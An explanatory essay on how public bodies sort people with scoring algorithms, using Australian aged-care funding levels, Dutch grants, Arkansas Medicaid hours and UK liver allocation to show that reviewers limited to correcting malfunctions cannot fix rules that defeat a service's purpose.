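# Algorithmic sorting of people in public services when reviewers may correct only malfunctions

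## How public services sort people and who checks the result

Public bodies in many countries use computer programs to sort people into categories that decide how much care, money or scrutiny each person gets. In Australian home care for older people, an assessor asks about walking, memory and the help a person already has, and enters the answers in a form. A program then returns a funding level. Officials can correct a mistake in the form but not the level itself, so if the answers are right, the assessor has to accept the level even if it looks too low for the person. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) put that instruction in talking points for the organisations that employ assessors, and later released them under freedom of information law. In October 2026 assessors still had no authority to replace a result, as EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human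 Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

Public services do a great deal of classification, which means placing people in categories that carry consequences. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the examples of judges consulting risk scores before trial and at sentencing, child services workers using predictive models to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies using algorithms to determine who is eligible for benefits. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) adds housing, school places and the profiling of job seekers. These systems differ greatly in how much discretion they leave the frontline official, meaning the assessor, caseworker or other official who deals with the person. A judge can disregard a risk score, but the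 Australian assessor must accept the funding level.

### From information to consequence

Most classification systems follow the same steps. Someone collects information about a person, and a program combines it into a score. Cut-off points turn the score into a category, and a law or agency policy attaches a consequence to that category.

An invented service makes the arithmetic plain. It asks ten questions, gives each answer between 0 and 4 points, and adds up the points. A total below 10 puts a person in level 1, a total from 10 to 19 in level 2, from 20 to 29 in level 3, and anything higher in level 4. Level 2 brings five hours of help a week and level 3 brings nine. A man who scores 19 gets five hours. His neighbour scores 20 and gets nine, though a single point on a single question separates them. The designers may also decide that some answers should count for more than others, and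 the score then becomes

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is an answer and each w is the weight on that answer.

Someone chose the questions, the weights, the cut-offs and the hours, but the form shows the official only the questions and answers. If the form has no question about stairs, a steep staircase cannot affect the score, even if the official can see it. If a cut-off is badly placed, accurate answers will still put people on the wrong side of it.

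The pattern varies between real systems. Australian home care has eight levels for ongoing services, each with its own quarterly budget, according to the department's guide for the public, *Support at Home program* (2026). With a speed camera, the car's speed leads directly to a fixed fine, without a score.

### Fixed rules, statistical models and mixtures of the two

In a fixed rule, people set the weights and cut-offs themselves, such as a certain fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. For a statistical model, designers collect records of past cases with known outcomes, and a computer estimates the weights that best predict those outcomes. Regression is the familiar method. Machine learning covers a wider family of methods, some of which can fit patterns too complex for anyone to write out as a sum.

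Many systems mix the two, including the Australian tool. In an internal email of October 2025, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released with the talking points, an official explained that the calculation has three layers. The legal rules spell out two of them but not the third, a set of regression equations for what the department calls compounding factors, which make life harder for one person than for another with similar abilities and help. An older person therefore cannot work out their level from the rules alone.

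The usual label for such a tool leaves this out. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it a "rules-based algorithm", and the trade publication HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the tool is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. The department may well be right, but the distinction makes little difference to the person whose level is too low.

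*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) treats rule-based programs and machine-learning classifiers as inflexible in the same sense. Rule-based programs apply criteria that somebody set in advance, classifiers apply patterns from old data, and neither can change its criteria when it meets an unusual case. Designers can rewrite the rules or retrain the model afterwards, which may help the next person. A machine-learning model can also draw very intricate boundaries between categories, but however closely these fit past cases, they are still fixed when a new kind of case turns up.

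Dutch speeding fines are an example that involves no machine learning. Until 1990 the Netherlands dealt with speeding under criminal law, and a driver who could show convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing might persuade the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. Then the country moved these offences into administrative law and built a computer system to process them. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) report in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that the reduction for a missing sign disappeared because the new law did not permit it and the new organisation had no means of granting it. Even if the camera was accurate and the fine was calculated correctly, a driver could have a fair complaint that nobody had the power to act on.

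Statistical models can be harder to challenge than a table of fines. A driver can read the table and argue that it is too harsh, but a weight in a regression equation reflects a pattern across thousands of strangers, and it is hard to know what arguing with it would involve. Whether anyone may change the result is a separate question of law.

### Why officials have discretion in the first place

Discretion is the authority to choose between outcomes by judging the individual case. The standard account of why officials have it is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Lipsky (1980). His street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges who meet citizens face to face and have wide latitude over what those citizens get. Lipsky's best-known claim is that these people make policy. A legislature may pass a welfare law, but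 the welfare policy the public experiences is the sum of what thousands of caseworkers do.

More rules do not necessarily reduce frontline workers' discretion. In Lipsky's day, welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that caseworkers could consistently follow only the most basic ones. Police officers had so many laws to enforce that they could not make an arrest for every offence they saw, so they had to choose which to act on.

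Lipsky gives three reasons why discretion persists. Some situations are too complicated for a set format; nobody can script how a police officer should enter a hostile encounter. Some tasks require a response to the human side of a case, as when a court weighs an offender's circumstances or a teacher notices what a particular child could do. Discretion also sustains officials' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the official, which helps both groups see the welfare state as legitimate.

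These reasons do not carry equal weight. The last explains why discretion is hard to remove but gives citizens little reason to want it. The other two are claims about the work itself, and they may not hold for a given task. Printing a parking permit, for example, requires no sensitive observation. An agency that forbids its assessors to depart from a formula in effect assumes that, for setting a budget, assessing an older person's needs is more like printing the permit than handling the hostile encounter. That assumption may be correct, but someone has to provide evidence for it.

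Large caseloads push officials into processing people in bulk, and Lipsky thought that at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Green takes up what Lipsky called the essential paradox of the job, that officials must treat everyone alike by following rules but must also respond to each person's circumstances. Doing more of one means doing less of the other. Reformers have tended to swing between the two. Lipsky describes some health planners writing set procedures for ambulance dispatchers while others replaced hospital admission clerks with health professionals, hoping for more sensitive judgement.

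### How computers moved discretion to the designers

In 1980 Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines". In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis described two Dutch agencies that had more or less handed such decisions to machines.

The better of their two stories is about student grants. At first, officials decided who deserved a grant and how much to give. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and rang students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. They gave one girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

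Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step means standardising the steps before it, so officials had less room for judgement as computers took over more of the work. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice pressed a button to accept. A 1986 law specified the assessment in great detail. From then on, staff typed in the students' forms, and the computer made and printed the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. By the late 1990s students were beginning to enter the data themselves, which reduced the need for typists too.

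Bovens and Zouridis call these stages the street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. At street level, an official handles the case and uses the computer to store files. At screen level, the official works through the computer, which automates much of the decision. At system level, officials handle individual cases only when someone complains, and the people who design and maintain the system matter most.

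This process still involves discretion, because whoever turns a statute into a decision tree has to interpret its many vague terms, such as what counts as income or which travel costs qualify. Caseworkers used to settle these questions case by case, but now a designer's answers apply to everybody. Bovens and Zouridis argue that designers have become the new policy makers, and that their choices are closer to legislating than to applying the law.

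Bovens and Zouridis also see benefits in the change. An expert system cannot look out of the window to see who came by car. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when such systems supported them fully. Most of the errors arose where the support was only partial and officials relied on it too heavily. In Bovens and Zouridis's view, however, the change also brings a new kind of arbitrariness, caused by rigidity rather than bias.

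Bovens and Zouridis draw on two Dutch agencies, a narrow base for a general theory, and they limit their claim accordingly. It covers large offices that process thousands of similar cases under detailed if-then law, and they leave open whether nursing, teaching or policing would change in the same way. Aged care assessment fits their scheme awkwardly because the assessor still meets the person face to face, as Lipsky's officials did, but the system determines the level of support, as it would for a student grant.

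Assessors still use some judgement. Pääkkönen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's idea that rigid rules shift discretion to whatever the rules leave uncertain. In a French industrial monopoly that Crozier studied, maintenance workers gained surprising power because machine breakdowns were the only events the rules could not schedule. In a needs assessment, the uncertain part is filling in the form. An assessor has to decide how to record a hesitant answer from someone too proud to admit to needing help, and the Australian department expects clinical judgement at that stage. This judgement does not give the assessor authority over the level, and an assessor who shades the answers to reach a better level is falsifying the record.

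### Where a person can step in

A human can intervene before a decision takes effect, during an internal review by the public body that made it, or in a tribunal or court.

Before a decision is issued, the frontline official may have the power to override the system's result, replacing it with a different one. A colleague may also check the draft decision. Dutch municipal social services, for example, used to have legal staff check welfare workers' decisions before issuing them. Intervention at this stage is quick and requires no action from the person concerned.

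A program can leave out this step even when the law provides for it. In Australia, job seekers must complete set activities to keep their payments. A 2022 change in the law gave officials new discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody updated the largely automated system that made the cancellations. It cancelled payments unlawfully for over two years, as iTnews reported in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published an inquiry into the cancellations as *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The agencies' own quality checks missed the problem throughout, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*.

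Internal review comes after the decision, and normally only if the person asks for it. Dutch law requires an objection procedure of this kind. In the Australian home care scheme, the older person or a registered supporter has 28 days from the notice of the decision to request a review in writing. Someone who does not know they can challenge the level, or is too ill to write, gets no review.

A tribunal or court is the last resort. It is independent of the agency but slower, and its powers depend on the kind of review the law provides.

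### Merits review and legality review

Suppose a council gives free bus passes to children who live more than three kilometres from school. A girl lives 2.8 kilometres away, along a fast road with no pavement, and the council turns her down.

In a legality review, the court checks only whether the council made the decision lawfully, meaning that it had the power to decide, applied the right rule, and gave the parents a fair chance to put their case. If it did, the refusal stands, whatever the judge thinks of the road. Otherwise, the court will typically set the refusal aside and leave the council to decide again.

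In a merits review, the reviewer looks at the case afresh to decide what the right decision is, and can usually replace the old decision with a new one. If the council's scheme allows exceptions for dangerous routes, a merits reviewer can study the road, disagree with the council and give the girl her pass.

Legality review is stronger than the example may suggest. Dutch courts test decisions against principles such as proportionality and equality, so they partly review the content of those decisions. A court can also find that a program misstates the law, even when the program runs exactly as its designers intended. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the designers of the student finance system programmed their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and that the administrative court rejected it.

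Merits review is weaker than it sounds when the rule is strict, because the reviewer generally has only the powers of the original official. If the council's scheme set a minimum of three kilometres and allowed no exceptions, the reviewer could measure the girl's route again, but she would still have to walk if it came to 2.8 kilometres.

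## The difference between a malfunction and a wrong rule

The girl who lives 2.8 kilometres from school might not get a bus pass for several reasons, and a reviewer who may only check the council's working can correct just some of them.

Perhaps a clerk typed the wrong house number, and she really lives 3.2 kilometres away. This is an input error, meaning false, missing or wrongly entered information about the person. Or perhaps the council's scheme measures distance along the road, but the program measures it in a straight line. This is a malfunction, a departure from the specification. The specification is the statement of what a system must do: its inputs, its rules or formula, and its outputs.

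Now suppose the address is right and the program measures along the road. The council created the scheme so that no child would have to walk a dangerous route, and it chose distance as the test of danger. The test works well enough for most children, but it fails this girl because the danger on her route is fast traffic. The scheme contains a specification error, which is a rule that gives a result that defeats the purpose of the service even when it is correctly applied to correct data.

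Her parents might instead think that no seven-year-old should have to walk more than two kilometres. The councillors considered that limit, worked out the cost, and decided to spend the money on libraries. The rule then does what the council wanted, and the parents are disputing a policy choice. Checking the rule for malfunctions cannot settle who is right.

A specification error and a disputed policy choice can look the same from outside. British rules for donor hearts used to put children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times as long as adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, announced that children would get much higher priority from the following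 week. No child could have moved up the old queue by finding a mistake in the computer's work. Whether the old rule was an error or a choice depends on what its designers wanted it to achieve.

### Built as specified, or the right thing to build

Software engineers distinguish verification, which tests whether a system was built as specified, from validation, which tests whether the specified system is the right one to build. A tester can verify the bus pass program by feeding in a hundred addresses, measuring the routes by hand and comparing the answers. Validating the scheme requires someone to go out and see which children are walking along which roads.

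Britain's liver transplant scheme provides an example of verification. Most adults on the waiting list compete by score, but some are on a separate list for variant syndromes, which include itching that no treatment relieves. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the program chooses between the lists at random, with a 90 per cent chance for the main list and a 10 per cent chance for the other. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 4,910 livers went through this draw. The variant list got 491 of them, exactly the specified share.

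That count cannot show whether one liver in ten is enough. NHS Blood and Transplant bases the share on the proportion of new patients who join the variant list. This is a reasonable starting point, but it ignores how badly those patients suffer. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, includes testimony from a patient on that list who waited two years for a transplant and could barely sleep or do basic tasks because of the itching. (PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts.) The patient objects to what the scheme counts as need, not to the random draw.

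### How much a perfect reviewer can correct

A hypothetical agency classifies 1,000 people and gets 100 of them wrong. In 20 cases the cause is an input error or a malfunction. In the other 80, the data are right and the program runs as specified, but the rule gives a result that defeats the purpose of the service.

The agency appoints a reviewer who looks at every case and never makes a mistake, but who may correct only input errors and malfunctions. She corrects 20 results. The other 80 people keep the wrong category, and the overall error rate falls from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. If m is the number of wrong results that come from input errors and malfunctions, and r is the number that come from the rule, the most she can correct is

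m / (m + r) = 20 / (20 + 80) = 20 per cent.

More training or staff will not raise that figure, which holds only if every case reaches her. If she sees only the people who complain, and half of each group complain, she corrects 10.

An audit after her review would find that all 1,000 results match the specification. The agency could truthfully report full compliance even though 80 people had the wrong level of care. Correcting the data can even leave someone worse off. If a mistaken answer had raised a person to the level of care they needed, the reviewer would have to correct it, and the person would lose that care.

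The harm from limiting the reviewer to malfunctions depends on how many of the 100 wrong results the rule caused. If the rule caused 5 and other faults caused 95, the limit would do little damage, and the agency might reasonably prefer the consistency. But the agency cannot learn the proportion from the reviewer's files, since she has no reason to record cases she may not correct. To find out, it would have to take a random sample of people, ask experienced assessors to judge their needs without seeing the computer's result, and then trace each disagreement to its cause. Even this would give only an estimate, because assessors disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong.

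### Coding faults and intended cuts in Arkansas

In real disputes, malfunctions and wrong rules occur together. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services changed how it set the hours of home help for disabled people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Under the new system, a nurse still visited and asked questions, but a formula set the hours.

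In 2018, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state on behalf of people in her position, and the lawsuit revealed how the formula worked. The software company had used a version that failed to account for diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

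Those were malfunctions, and the remedy was to correct the code. But the formula also cut the hours of people whose calculations were correct. The state argued that using a formula was fairer than letting each nurse set the hours, and nurses may well have been inconsistent. If the new hours were enough for people to live safely at home, the cuts were a policy choice they could dislike but not call an error. But if the hours left people without food or clean clothes, the formula defeated the purpose of home care, even when the program applied it correctly.

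Dobbs could not have told these causes apart on her own, since each would have left her with the same smaller number of hours. Her lawyers needed the formula to find the coding faults. Those faults were easier to prove than the inadequacy of the hours, which creates a risk that an agency will fix the code, announce that the system now works, and keep the cuts it always meant to make.

### What the liver score measures

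The dispute over British livers turns on a single line of a formula. Before March 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. The present scheme ranks most adults nationally by a Transplant Benefit Score:

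score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The program calculates both quantities from 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Someone reading the formula would expect it to favour younger patients, who have more years to gain.

The UK's liver transplant matching algorithm puts younger patients at a disadvantage because its calculation stops at five years, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* About 85 per cent of patients are alive five years after a transplant, so nearly every group can expect to live about 4.5 of those five years. Expected survival with a transplant is therefore almost the same for everyone, and the score mostly reflects how soon each patient would die without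 one. Younger patients tend to live longer without a transplant, which lowers their scores.

Two invented patients, aged 62 and 30, are waiting for a transplant. Without it, the older patient can expect to live 1.5 of the next five years and the younger one 3. With it, both can expect 4.5. The older patient scores 3 and the younger one 1.5, so the older patient comes first. Over their whole lives, the older patient might gain 12 years from the transplant and the younger one 35.

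A patient group described this problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The designers had chosen a five-year limit because they had no data beyond five years. More data has accumulated since then, and the joint statement by the patient organisations asks NHS Blood and Transplant to give more weight to the years beyond the limit. The organisations also quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in The Lancet Healthy Longevity, which found that the predicted benefit was greater for older patients not ill enough to join the list than for many younger patients with severe disease. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. The waiting times are weaker evidence than the modelling, because a scheme that puts the most urgent patients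 first will make other patients wait.

The working group behind the score wanted to minimize deaths on the waiting list and maximize survival from the day a patient registers. The five-year limit serves the first aim well enough to be a defensible policy choice, because it sends livers to people in immediate danger. But it ignores most of the years that a 30-year-old could gain, so it works against the second aim and is a specification error by that standard.

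Results on the first aim are mixed. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, according to the ninety-month review. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies showing that the new scheme saves more lives than the old one, but they suspect the gain comes from better measurement of need and the move to national sharing, because the score takes so little account of how long people live after a transplant.

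The formula's treatment of cancer was a clearer mistake. It gave patients with liver cancer a longer expected survival on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. Its designers had used different data to estimate separate sets of equations for people with and without cancer, so neither set looked wrong on its own. The error became visible only when researchers simulated the same patient with and without the disease. For the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score. A reader commenting beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues partly defends the formula. Citing a reply by Raj and colleagues in The Lancet, the reader says that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify giving some of them lower priority, but not predicting that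 a patient would live longer by having cancer.

The scheme has had a true malfunction too. On 11 September 2019, while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, NHS Blood and Transplant accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver program, which altered how many patients appeared in the matching list. Staff removed the change eight days later. By November 2019, the scheme's monitoring committee had raised concerns about how few livers patients with cancer were getting, and NHS Blood and Transplant agreed to look into it. The new estimates, which corrected the error over cancer, arrived in October 2022, about three years after the committee had noticed the problem.

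The complaint about age has taken even longer. In September 2025, a draft of an official review recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable and that patients have an appeals process. In *NLOS*, its response to the draft, the charity PSC Support supported both ideas but objected that adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. That December, ten years after the patient group's warning, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow.

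Some of the delay is justified. Staff could remove the untested change without asking whether anyone deserved it. A new formula needs evidence and argument because it moves livers from some patients to others, and those who lose out may die. But arguing about the next formula does not help a patient who is waiting now. Narayanan and colleagues draw on a 2023 Financial Times investigation, which reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discovered that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal. The official policy does mention mechanisms for exceptional cases that its guidelines do not cover. It also lets hospitals choose the recipient when a donor has died after the heart stopped, which PSC Support calls a lifeline for some of its patients.

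### Harm that comes from ranking itself

A better formula for allocating livers would still leave some people without a transplant. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) ask how much of the harm comes from ranking people at all. They use a mathematical model to compare two ways of allocating B places among a larger number of people.

Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the first category, then everyone in the second, and carries on until the places run out. People in the category where this happens all have the same chance:

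chance = places left ÷ people in the category

Everybody above them gets a place and everybody below them gets nothing. Under weighted sharing, each category gets a fixed share of the places from the start, so

chance = (category's share × B) ÷ people in the category

up to a maximum of 1. No category is shut out, although people in the favoured ones still do better.

Moon and Guha then divide the people in each category into subgroups. They assume that nobody discriminates, so two people in the same category always have the same chance. Gaps between subgroups can still arise, because one subgroup may have more of its members in the favoured category.

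Their example uses October 2024 figures on the shelter population of a large North American city. They suppose that the city can house 5 per cent of the people in shelters and puts families ahead of single adults for permanent housing. Refugees are more likely than others to be in families, so strict ranking would house 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of everyone else. The gap is about one percentage point, but it gives refugees a 26 per cent better chance of being housed. With weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, this advantage falls to 13 per cent.

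The choice of measure matters most when places are very scarce. Suppose one group has a 40 per cent chance of a place and another has a 1 per cent chance, which makes the first group 40 times as likely to get one. If the agency finds a little more money and both chances rise by one percentage point, the first group is then about 20 times as likely to get a place, but the gap between the groups is still 39 points. Moon and Guha argue that the ratio is closer to what people in the queue experience. They may be right, but they did not ask people in shelters.

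The percentages come from a model of a single round of allocation, not from observing the city's decisions. The model uses arbitrary weights, and in the weighted version some places stay empty once a category is full. The percentages therefore illustrate a mechanism and do not measure harm in a real service. Still, the mechanism is hard to avoid. Many people would support a city's choice to house families first, but that choice may create an unintended gap between refugees and others. A reviewer with full power to override could house a single man only by taking the place from someone else, whereas more housing would help him without displacing anyone.

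### Systems that fail their own specification

Focusing on programs that faithfully apply bad rules may seem misplaced if few programs apply their rules faithfully. Narayanan (2025) raises this concern about hiring software in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, citing *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji and colleagues, to support the claim that many of these products may not work. One tool that rated job applicants on video gave the same recording much higher scores when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

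Public services also have malfunctions, and these may not be found quickly. The unlawful cancellations of Australian job seekers' payments lasted over two years, compared with eight days for the liver program's fault. In the invented agency, more malfunctions would mean a larger m and more useful work for the confined reviewer. She would also need access to the specification and the code to recognise a malfunction.

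The objection is a good reason to check first that the program matches the document. Nobody in Arkansas could judge the formula fairly while the program was applying a different one. But widespread malfunctions do not make wrong rules rare, and a system can easily have both. An agency that works only on making the program match the document will still not know whether the document's rules are good.

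The video tool is also a weak example for the objection, because whether it malfunctioned depends on its specification. It failed if it was meant to predict who would do well in a job, but if it was meant to apply whatever patterns a computer had found in earlier videos, it may have worked perfectly even when it responded to the bookshelf.

### When the specification is vague

Whether a wrong result is a malfunction or a specification error often depends on which document counts as the specification. A court rejected the Dutch student grants program's treatment of travel expenses, which followed the designers' decision tree but not the statute. That treatment was a malfunction if the statute is the specification, and a specification error if the decision tree is.

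Narayanan argues that some rules may have no settled purpose to defeat, drawing on a 1959 paper by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In Lindblom's account, administrators usually compare actual policies before they have agreed on goals, and learn how much they value safety or freedom by seeing which policy they prefer. Designers need a stated target before they can build an algorithm, so they may have to choose one that officials never agreed on, and they may pick what is easy to measure. The five-year limit on liver survival looks like such a choice.

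The distinction is weaker when a service's purpose is vague, but it still holds. Two people who disagree about the purpose can apply a written formula to the same answers and get the same score. If the program gives a different score, they have found a malfunction. To show that a rule defeats its purpose, they need to know what happened to people afterwards and agree on what the service was for. If the purpose is vague, they may never agree, and the complaint starts to become a dispute about policy.

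Some cases will remain hard to classify as either a malfunction or a wrong rule. Suppose the council's scheme offered a pass to any child with a dangerous walk, and the programmers used the speed limit to decide which roads were dangerous. On a road where everyone ignores the limit, one person could say the program failed to apply the scheme, and another could say the programmers chose a poor test. How far a reviewer may look behind the program to the scheme, or behind the scheme to its purpose, is a question of law.

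The scheme's wording therefore affects what a reviewer can correct, and the agency usually controls that wording. If the scheme grants a pass to any child with a dangerous walk, a program that ignores the fast road is malfunctioning, and the reviewer can give the girl her pass. If the only criterion is three kilometres, the reviewer must turn her down. An agency that doesn't want its results corrected has an incentive to write the narrower version.

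## Australian aged care, where assessors may not change the result

Since 1 November 2025, a trained assessor has interviewed each older person who applies for home care in Australia and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form linked to an algorithm that produces a funding level. An assessment delegate, the official with the legal power to decide, then approves that level. If the answers are accurate, neither the assessor nor the delegate may choose a different level of ongoing home support.

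The plan to replace two assessment programmes with one came from the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a public inquiry that reported in February 2021. Mark Butler, the health and ageing minister, cited its recommendation when he defended the system, as Aged Care Insite reported. But the recommendation does not settle whether assessors should be able to depart from the result, since a single assessment process could also allow that.

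### From answers to a budget

The form includes 11 standard clinical tools, and the assessor uses the ones that suit the person, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). An assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. Officials told a Senate inquiry in March 2026 that assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

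The algorithm uses the answers in three layers. The first covers what a person can do. Two hypothetical women, Joan and Mavis, both need help to shower and cook, so they are alike in this layer. The second covers how well the person's needs are already met. Joan's daughter lives with her and helps every morning, while Mavis lives alone, so Mavis has more unmet need.

The third layer uses the regression equations to adjust for compounding factors. In the simplest kind of regression, each factor that applies to a person adds a fixed amount. If frequent falls add 2 points and poor eyesight adds 1, Mavis, who has both problems, gets 3 extra points. But she may be in more danger than that sum suggests, because she already falls often and can't see what she might trip over. Designers can add a further term for people with both problems if their data include enough such people to estimate it.

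The equations also depend on what their designers chose to predict. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts scored how much support each person would need, based on the person's answers. An equation that fits these scores well will roughly reproduce the experts' average judgement about people with the same answers. That may be a good guide for most people, but the score will be too low for someone whose main difficulty the form does not capture.

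The same commentary argues that each of the 11 tools has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the algorithm combines them. Whether they compound depends on how the algorithm combines them. If it adds up many scores, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Errors do more damage if a single wrong answer can block a person from a higher level. The commentary's stronger point is that no studies have examined how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to need.

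The result can be one of eight levels in Support at Home, the main programme, or a place in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme. It can also be that the person is not eligible for ongoing help. *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide by Mable, an online platform for hiring care workers, lists the budgets that took effect on 1 November 2025.

| Level | Annual budget, to the nearest dollar (A$) | Roughly per week (A$) |
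|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,731 | 206 |
| 2 | 16,034 | 308 |
| 3 | 21,966 | 422 |
| 4 | 29,696 | 571 |
| 5 | 39,697 | 763 |
| 6 | 48,114 | 925 |
| 7 | 58,148 | 1,118 |
| 8 | 78,106 | 1,502 |

A one-level error can deprive a person of a lot of care. Someone at level 4 gets about $10,000 less a year than someone at level 5, and the gap between levels 7 and 8 is almost $20,000. A separate algorithm sorts Support at Home applicants into priority categories, so a person can get the right level but too low a place in the queue.

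The department did not reassess people who already had home care packages when it moved them to the new programme, so any loss comes at a later reassessment. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person with a brain tumour whom the algorithm moved, after a reassessment, from level 3 of the old scheme's four levels to level 3 of eight. The petitioner, their partner, writes that they can no longer afford physiotherapy. One family's account cannot show whether a mistaken answer or the formula caused this, but the assessor could have corrected only a mistaken answer.

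### How the law removes the choice

Under the Aged Care Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), officials first decide whether a person qualifies for a needs assessment. After the assessment, a delegate can approve access to funded services under section 65. Section 78 then covers the classification level, which sets the budget.

In an internal email of 14 October 2025, the department explained that under section 78 the delegate decides the level, but must do so according to criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The criteria for ongoing home support are in section 81-10 of the Rules. The department considers that section so prescriptive that a delegate cannot approve an ongoing level different from the algorithm's result.

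On this reading, the strictness comes from the Rules more than from the Act. If section 81-10 allowed exceptions, a delegate who followed it might have a real choice even with section 78 unchanged. The department told assessment organisations that it had clear legal guidance for its position. The guidance remains confidential because the department withheld several pages of the released papers under the exemption for legal privilege.

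The Rules make the algorithm's result binding but do not include its regression equations. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (April 2025) has a section defining "home support compounding factors", but defining the factors does not show how much each one counts.

A person whose health gets worse can apply for a new classification, and the Rules provide for an assessment after they apply (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). This helps if the person's answers have changed. If the old answers are still accurate, a second assessment under the same formula should give the same level.

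### The overrides that remained

Guidance from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing for 1 November 2025 still let assessors override the algorithm to recommend certain short-term services, including the Restorative Care Pathway and the End-of-Life Pathway. The Restorative Care Pathway helps people regain independence, mainly through allied health services such as physiotherapy. The department describes the End-of-Life Pathway as being for people diagnosed with three months or less to live. Assessors could also override the result to recommend transition care or residential care, provided they did not also recommend ongoing home support.

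Assessors could not use the override to change a level of ongoing home support, and the guidance gave a move from level 3 to level 4 as an example of a forbidden change. This limit is strange because an assessor could conclude, against the algorithm, that a woman belonged in a nursing home, which is a far bigger change to her life than one more level of help, but not that one more level would let her stay in her own house.

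The software still had an override function, which asked the assessor for a reason. The instruction and the monitoring behind it stopped assessors from using the function for home support. From 1 November the department planned to check regularly how assessors used it, and to raise any use outside the guidance with their employers as part of contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted. Even so, the employers had a good reason to comply, because the five-year assessment contracts were worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

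The department's talking points also included answers to questions it expected. According to one, assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, but were to consider using culturally appropriate tools within the form. Another dealt with whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. It described the algorithm's three layers and said that people with similar characteristics and needs would get the same funding. It offered no exception for a person whose hardship fell outside those layers.

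The department issued the revised manual on 31 October, the day before the scheme began, and planned to phone the assessment organisations about it. Earlier departmental guidance had promised an override, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, a consultant who had helped design the tool as a member of an advisory working group, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

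Officials told the Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before assessors learned of it. When senators asked who had made the decision, the answer was "government".

### What the delegate checks

At the March 2026 hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what a decision-maker was for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the delegate was a check and balance within the assessment, making sure that the assessor had filled in the tool as trained. Atkinson also said that the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

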